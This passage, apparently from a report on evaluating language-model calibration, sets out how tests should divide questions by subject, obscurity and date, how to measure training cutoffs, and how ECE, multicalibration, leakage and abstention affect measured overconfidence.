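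Stale facts pose a different problem, because the model remembers them strongly and training can reward misplaced confidence in them. In the earlier example of national leaders, a fifth leave office each year. If the answer key dates from the cutoff, outdated answers count as correct, and the best confidence to report is the model's accuracy at the cutoff, 95%. Even if training works as intended, the model will be 34 points overconfident two years after the cutoff.

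A current answer key would help. Suppose the developer does this training six months after the cutoff. Accuracy on leaders is by then

$$0.95 \times 0.8^{0.5} \approx 0.85$$

so the reward favours reporting 85%, and the model learns to be less sure of leaders than of capital cities. It has learned the right discount for information that is six months old. After two years its accuracy will be 61%, and if it still reports 85% it will be 24 points overconfident. To do better, it would have to practise with keys from several dates, see the relevant date in each prompt and learn to lower its confidence as the gap grows. The signal for outdated facts that Elbadry and colleagues found would give such training something to work with.

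## How tests should divide questions by subject and date

A legal question may be hard, obscure and dependent on recent rulings all at once, so a single calibration score for law mixes three possible causes of error. To separate them, researchers have to group questions by subject, obscurity and date, ask the model for its confidence in each answer, and report results for each group as well as the average. They have already built most of the parts of such a test, though usually for other purposes.

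### Choosing strata before seeing the answers

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* provides a good basic grid, with 500 questions for every combination of subject and number of correct answers. However, its dataset includes only topics with many Wikipedia page views. This filter, together with a check for invalid entries, removed 92.4% of the data. A test that includes obscure facts should keep topics with few page views and group its questions by page views.

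Page views show how familiar a name is, but not how well documented a fact about it is. The thin-data view predicts the most overconfidence when the name is familiar and the fact is rare, as with the 1890 mayor of a well-known town. Testing this requires, for each question, page views for the name and a count of documents that mention both the name and the answer. Researchers can count documents in the model's training data if it is public, or use Wikipedia articles as a stand-in if it isn't. The page views should date from before the model's cutoff, because someone who became famous after the cutoff was still obscure when the developer collected the data.

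Tests should also divide questions only by what someone could know before seeing the right answer. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models that screen text for harmful content, found that Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. Dividing items by the correct label shows which kind of mistake the model makes, but it would make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model is 80% sure that each of 100 messages is harmful, and 80 of them are. It looks 20 points underconfident on the harmful messages, because it is right about all of them, and 80 points overconfident on the harmless ones, because it is wrong about all of them.

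The same problem would arise if a researcher compared facts that had changed since the cutoff with facts that hadn't, because a model's training data wouldn't show which leaders, for example, had since left office. A fairer test would compare kinds of fact that often change, such as national leaders, with kinds that seldom do, such as capital cities.

### Measuring each model's cutoff

Stated cutoffs are a poor basis for dividing questions by date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that a model has no knowledge of later events. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023,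 it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November visit.

Asking the model for its cutoff can produce an even larger error. Pęzik and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff and almost three years before the one its developer stated.

Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. A model cannot know about events after its release unless the developer later adds news to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. But both approaches leave out the months around the cutoff, when training data are thinnest, and newer models may replace the one being tested before enough later events have occurred.

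The alternative is to measure the cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 9,000 four-option questions about Chinese and American finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The researchers fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts at a high level, declines steadily and ends at a low level. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much the estimated dates varied.

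| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Middle 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

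GPT-6 Astra seems to know some facts from May, after its stated cutoff. The matching dates for the Claude models don't mean their knowledge is complete up to the stated month, since Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. A test should therefore divide questions into three periods for each model: before, during and after the decline in its accuracy. The same question may belong to different periods for different models.

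Tests should also measure the dates separately for each subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on market-wide price movements, in June on industries and supply chains, and in August on economic policy. Llama 3.3 showed a larger gap between its dates for news and financial figures.

Accuracy could also fall because later questions are harder. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older Qwen models, whose accuracy stayed near 25%, the level expected from guessing. This shows that later questions weren't harder to guess, but not whether later facts are harder to learn, because the older models hadn't learned any of the answers. A newer model whose training data cover the whole period would be a better check.

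Tests should date each question by when its answer first became public, which may be later than the event. Li and colleagues date September's economic figures to October if the government released them then. They acknowledge that some facts may have circulated earlier among professionals or in places they couldn't trace.

### How many questions each stratum needs

Dividing a test into many strata leaves fewer questions in each, and ECE is misleading when there are few. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 50% sure of every answer in a stratum, and the researcher sorts the answers into bins of ten. A bin will often contain four or six right answers instead of five, and sometimes three or seven. Because ECE uses absolute values, these differences don't cancel. For a bin of n answers with a true chance p of being right, the average difference is approximately

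$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

The exact averages for a perfectly calibrated model are:

| Answers in each bin | ECE from chance, 50% accuracy | ECE from chance, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

With ten answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of about 0.12 from chance alone. The size of this bias depends on accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, so a model can have different ECEs on two subjects of unequal difficulty even if it is perfectly calibrated on both.

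*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that corrected versions of ECE have less of this bias. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction from some of the answers and measures how much it helps on others. A correction that fits only chance patterns can't raise the estimate on answers that weren't used to learn it.

Signed overconfidence has no such bias, because chance errors in the two directions cancel on average, but it still needs a confidence interval. At 50% accuracy, the 95% interval is roughly 10 points either way with 100 questions and 5 points with 400. Estimating the difference between two strata to within 5 points takes about 770 questions in each.

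Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* how much an unsigned average can leave out. They had a Qwen agent answer 300 questions by searching for information in up to six steps. At each step, the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be right. The results are grouped by step rather than by subject, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean confidence | Success rate | Overconfidence | After one correction for all steps |
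|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −16.6 points | −7.2 points |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −2.5 points | −2.7 points |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +16.3 points | +1.4 points |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +27.8 points | +26.3 points |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +28.3 points | +31.6 points |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +32.0 points | +41.4 points |

Pooled expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.125. A correction fitted to all the steps together reduced it to 0.028, but the agent was still at least 26 points overconfident from the fourth step onwards.

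Calculating ECE for each step did not help much either. The highest value was 2.3 times the pooled figure, but when Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated agent with the same number of runs at each step, the median ratio was 2.2. They also excluded steps with fewer than 30 runs from this comparison, which removed the two most overconfident steps. They recommend reporting signed overconfidence for every stratum and giving the number of cases in small strata instead of leaving them out.

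A full grid of six subjects, three levels of obscurity and three periods has 54 strata, which would take 21,600 questions at 400 per stratum. A smaller test could concentrate on the strata where the explanations lead to different predictions, such as rare facts about famous and obscure people. Questions about the same event should count as one group when calculating confidence intervals, since a model that didn't learn about the event will probably get them all wrong.

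Tests should report two averages alongside the individual results. The pooled average reflects the test's mix of questions, while the equally weighted average counts every stratum equally, however few questions it has. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses a third kind, which takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each subject and weights it by the number of questions. For the model that stated 75% confidence on both geography and law, this would give 0.15 instead of zero. But in one of the paper's examples, this average is only 0.07 and one subject still exceeds the allowed error.

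### Separating subject from difficulty

If a model is more overconfident on law than on geography, the next step is to compare legal and geographical questions that it gets right equally often. The researcher divides each subject into small groups of questions, such as those on minor court rulings from before the cutoff, and measures difficulty on one half of each group and overconfidence on the other, as Juslin and colleagues did. The researcher has to match groups, because sorting single questions by whether the model got them right would repeat the problem in *Safety-Flag*.

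The researcher can then calculate what overconfidence would be if both subjects had the same mix of difficulty:

$$O_{\text{matched}} = \sum_d \pi_d\, O_d$$

where $O_d$ is overconfidence at difficulty level d and $\pi_d$ is that level's share of the common mix. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) adjusts ECE in this way to compare a Qwen model in two settings that gave it different mixes of problems. With invented numbers, the calculation for two subjects might look like this:

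| Subject | Overconfidence, 80% accuracy | Overconfidence, 40% accuracy | Share of harder questions | Overall | With equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | −5 points | +15 points | 20% | −1 point | +5 points |
| Law | −4 points | +21 points | 70% | +13.5 points | +8.5 points |

The gap between the subjects shrinks from 14.5 points to 3.5, so about three quarters of the original gap came from law having more hard questions. If the hardest geography questions were easier than the easiest legal ones, the researcher could not make this comparison by weighting and would have to write more questions.

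### Calibration in overlapping groups

A question can belong to several groups at once, such as law, recent events and obscure facts. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Multicalibration* to make predictions about people fair to different parts of a population.

Correcting each group separately doesn't achieve this when groups overlap, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes. Suppose a model is 15 points overconfident on law and 20 points overconfident on recent events. Applying both corrections would lower its confidence on a recent legal question by 35 points, even if it was only 20 points overconfident on such questions.

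Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models. Their basic algorithm rounds each confidence to a fixed grid, then finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by the size of the combination. If legal answers given with 75% confidence are right 60% of the time, it changes their confidence to 60%. This may worsen the calibration of another group that contains some of the same questions, so the algorithm repeats the search until no group exceeds the allowed error.

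The allowed error is larger for small groups. If $s_g$ is a group's share of the questions, the requirement is

$$\text{average squared calibration error in } g < \frac{\alpha}{s_g}$$

With α at 0.001, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy can be at most 4.5 points for a subject that makes up half the test, but as much as 32 points for one that makes up 1%. A model can therefore meet the standard overall while its confidence is badly wrong on a rare subject.

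The basic algorithm also tends to fit chance patterns in small groups. Detommaso and colleagues reduced this problem by correcting larger sets of answers at once and stopping when the corrections no longer helped on separate data. They tested the methods on MMLU with four models. They grouped the prompts by a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about each one. The table gives average squared calibration error by subject.

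| Subject | No correction | One correction for all questions | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| Average of all 16 subjects | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

Multicalibration gave the best average result, but a single correction that ignored the groups achieved most of the improvement. So most of the miscalibration in these fairly small models seems to have been common to all subjects, as it was in Chhikara's results for dates, numbers, people and places. Multicalibration might have helped more if the groups had been based directly on subject.

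Multicalibration can also take much more data than ordinary calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the error takes about four times as many examples for ordinary calibration. For multicalibration, it takes about eight times as many if the list of groups can grow as the target gets stricter. The original 2018 algorithm needed about 128 times as many. With a fixed list of groups, multicalibration also takes about four times as many, though the starting number can be large if the groups overlap in many combinations. A test with a few dozen fixed strata is therefore manageable if each has enough questions.

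A fixed list of subjects can still miss a problem that doesn't follow subject lines. Testers could also use Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method, which searches for regions of similar error, and then confirm any findings with separate questions.

### Leaked, outdated and filtered questions

Once a test is public, later models may train on its questions and answers. This training raises a model's accuracy on those questions and makes its high confidence look justified. Recording when each question and its answer became public shows which models could have trained on them. Test designers can check more directly by keeping some questions in each group private, since a model that does much better on the public questions has probably trained on those.

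To measure what a model remembers, a test should have it answer without a search tool. Restricting a search to earlier dates doesn't reliably exclude later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, with dates limited to January through September 2024, and still got a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October.

A question's wording can also give away its answer. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and questions written from them tend to include details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one set of four-option questions made from the news, and it answered up to 80% of the later questions correctly without having read about the events. Running a similar model on each stratum would show how much of the accuracy after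 the cutoff comes from such clues.

Answers also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used tests of factual accuracy and found that a considerable portion of their questions had outdated answers. With an old answer key, a model that names the current prime minister with 95% confidence looks badly overconfident, while one that names the previous prime minister looks well calibrated. Each answer in the key should have a start date and, where needed, an end date, and graders should record formerly correct answers separately from other mistakes.

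Each stratum should include a random sample from a defined source, such as all the court rulings in a database, because keeping only questions that models get wrong introduces bias. Researchers who also want a harder set can report it separately and name the models they used to select it.

### Models that decline to answer

If a model may abstain, the questions it answers are no longer a fair sample of the stratum. Suppose a model is 90% sure of 60 answers and gets 54 right, and is 40% sure of another 40 and gets 8 right. If it answers all 100, it is overconfident by 8 points. If it abstains whenever it is less than 50% sure, its measured overconfidence is zero, although its confidence in each answer hasn't changed.

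The solution is to ask every question twice, in separate conversations. The first time, the model may abstain, and the researcher records how often it does. The second time, it must give its best answer and the probability that this answer is right. For agents that stop when their confidence is low, Lin and colleagues similarly recommend switching off the stopping rule or correcting for its effect on which cases researchers observe.

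Second-round answers also show how much a model knows about the questions it declined to answer in the first round. When Qian and colleagues required answers, GPT-5 was right about many facts it had said it didn't know. Requiring an answer may also change a model's stated confidence, which depends on the prompt. Researchers should therefore ask for confidence in both rounds on some questions and measure the difference on those the model answers both times.

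### A sample results table

The numbers below are invented. Accuracy, confidence and discrimination come from the round in which the model had to answer, and abstention comes from the round in which it could abstain. The periods are based on a cutoff measured separately for each subject. The table omits the months of declining accuracy to save space.

| Stratum | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence, with 95% interval | AUROC | Abstention |
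|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, well known, before decline | 1,500 | 92% | 88% | −4 ± 1 points | 0.74 | 1% |
| Geography, obscure, before decline | 400 | 45% | 62% | +17 ± 5 points | 0.66 | 18% |
| Geography, after cutoff | 400 | 12% | 24% | +12 ± 3 points | 0.61 | 71% |
| Law, well known, before decline | 1,500 | 80% | 83% | +3 ± 2 points | 0.72 | 3% |
| Law, obscure, before decline | 400 | 44% | 70% | +26 ± 5 points | 0.60 | 9% |
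| Law, after cutoff | 100 | 10% | 35% | +25 ± 6 points | 0.58 | 52% |
| All questions pooled | 4,300 | 70% | 75% | +5 ± 1 points | 0.81 | 12% |
| Strata weighted equally | – | 47% | 60% | +13 ± 2 points | 0.65 | 26% |

Pooled overconfidence is only 5 points because 3,000 of the 4,300 questions are about well-known facts. The pooled AUROC is higher than the AUROC in any single stratum because much of it comes from the model's greater confidence on well-known facts than on obscure or recent ones. Within a stratum, the model's confidence is less useful for identifying wrong answers.

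The model is almost equally accurate on the two obscure strata, but it is 9 points more overconfident on law (plus or minus about 7), so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A fuller table would divide these strata by name familiarity, to check whether the legal questions involve more famous names.

### What developers publish

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), like Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, looked for calibration results in developers' reports. Their survey, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, covered reports from ten developers on major models released after GPT-4 and found no calibration metrics in any of them. Some reports gave accuracy on factual tests such as SimpleQA, but none compared it with the model's confidence. The survey, from November 2026, did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

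Hu and colleagues want every benchmark to report measures such as ECE and the Brier score alongside accuracy. Some developers could provide these results by subject with little extra work. Anthropic, for example, has a 41-subject test and would mainly need to add a second round in which the model must give an answer and state its confidence.
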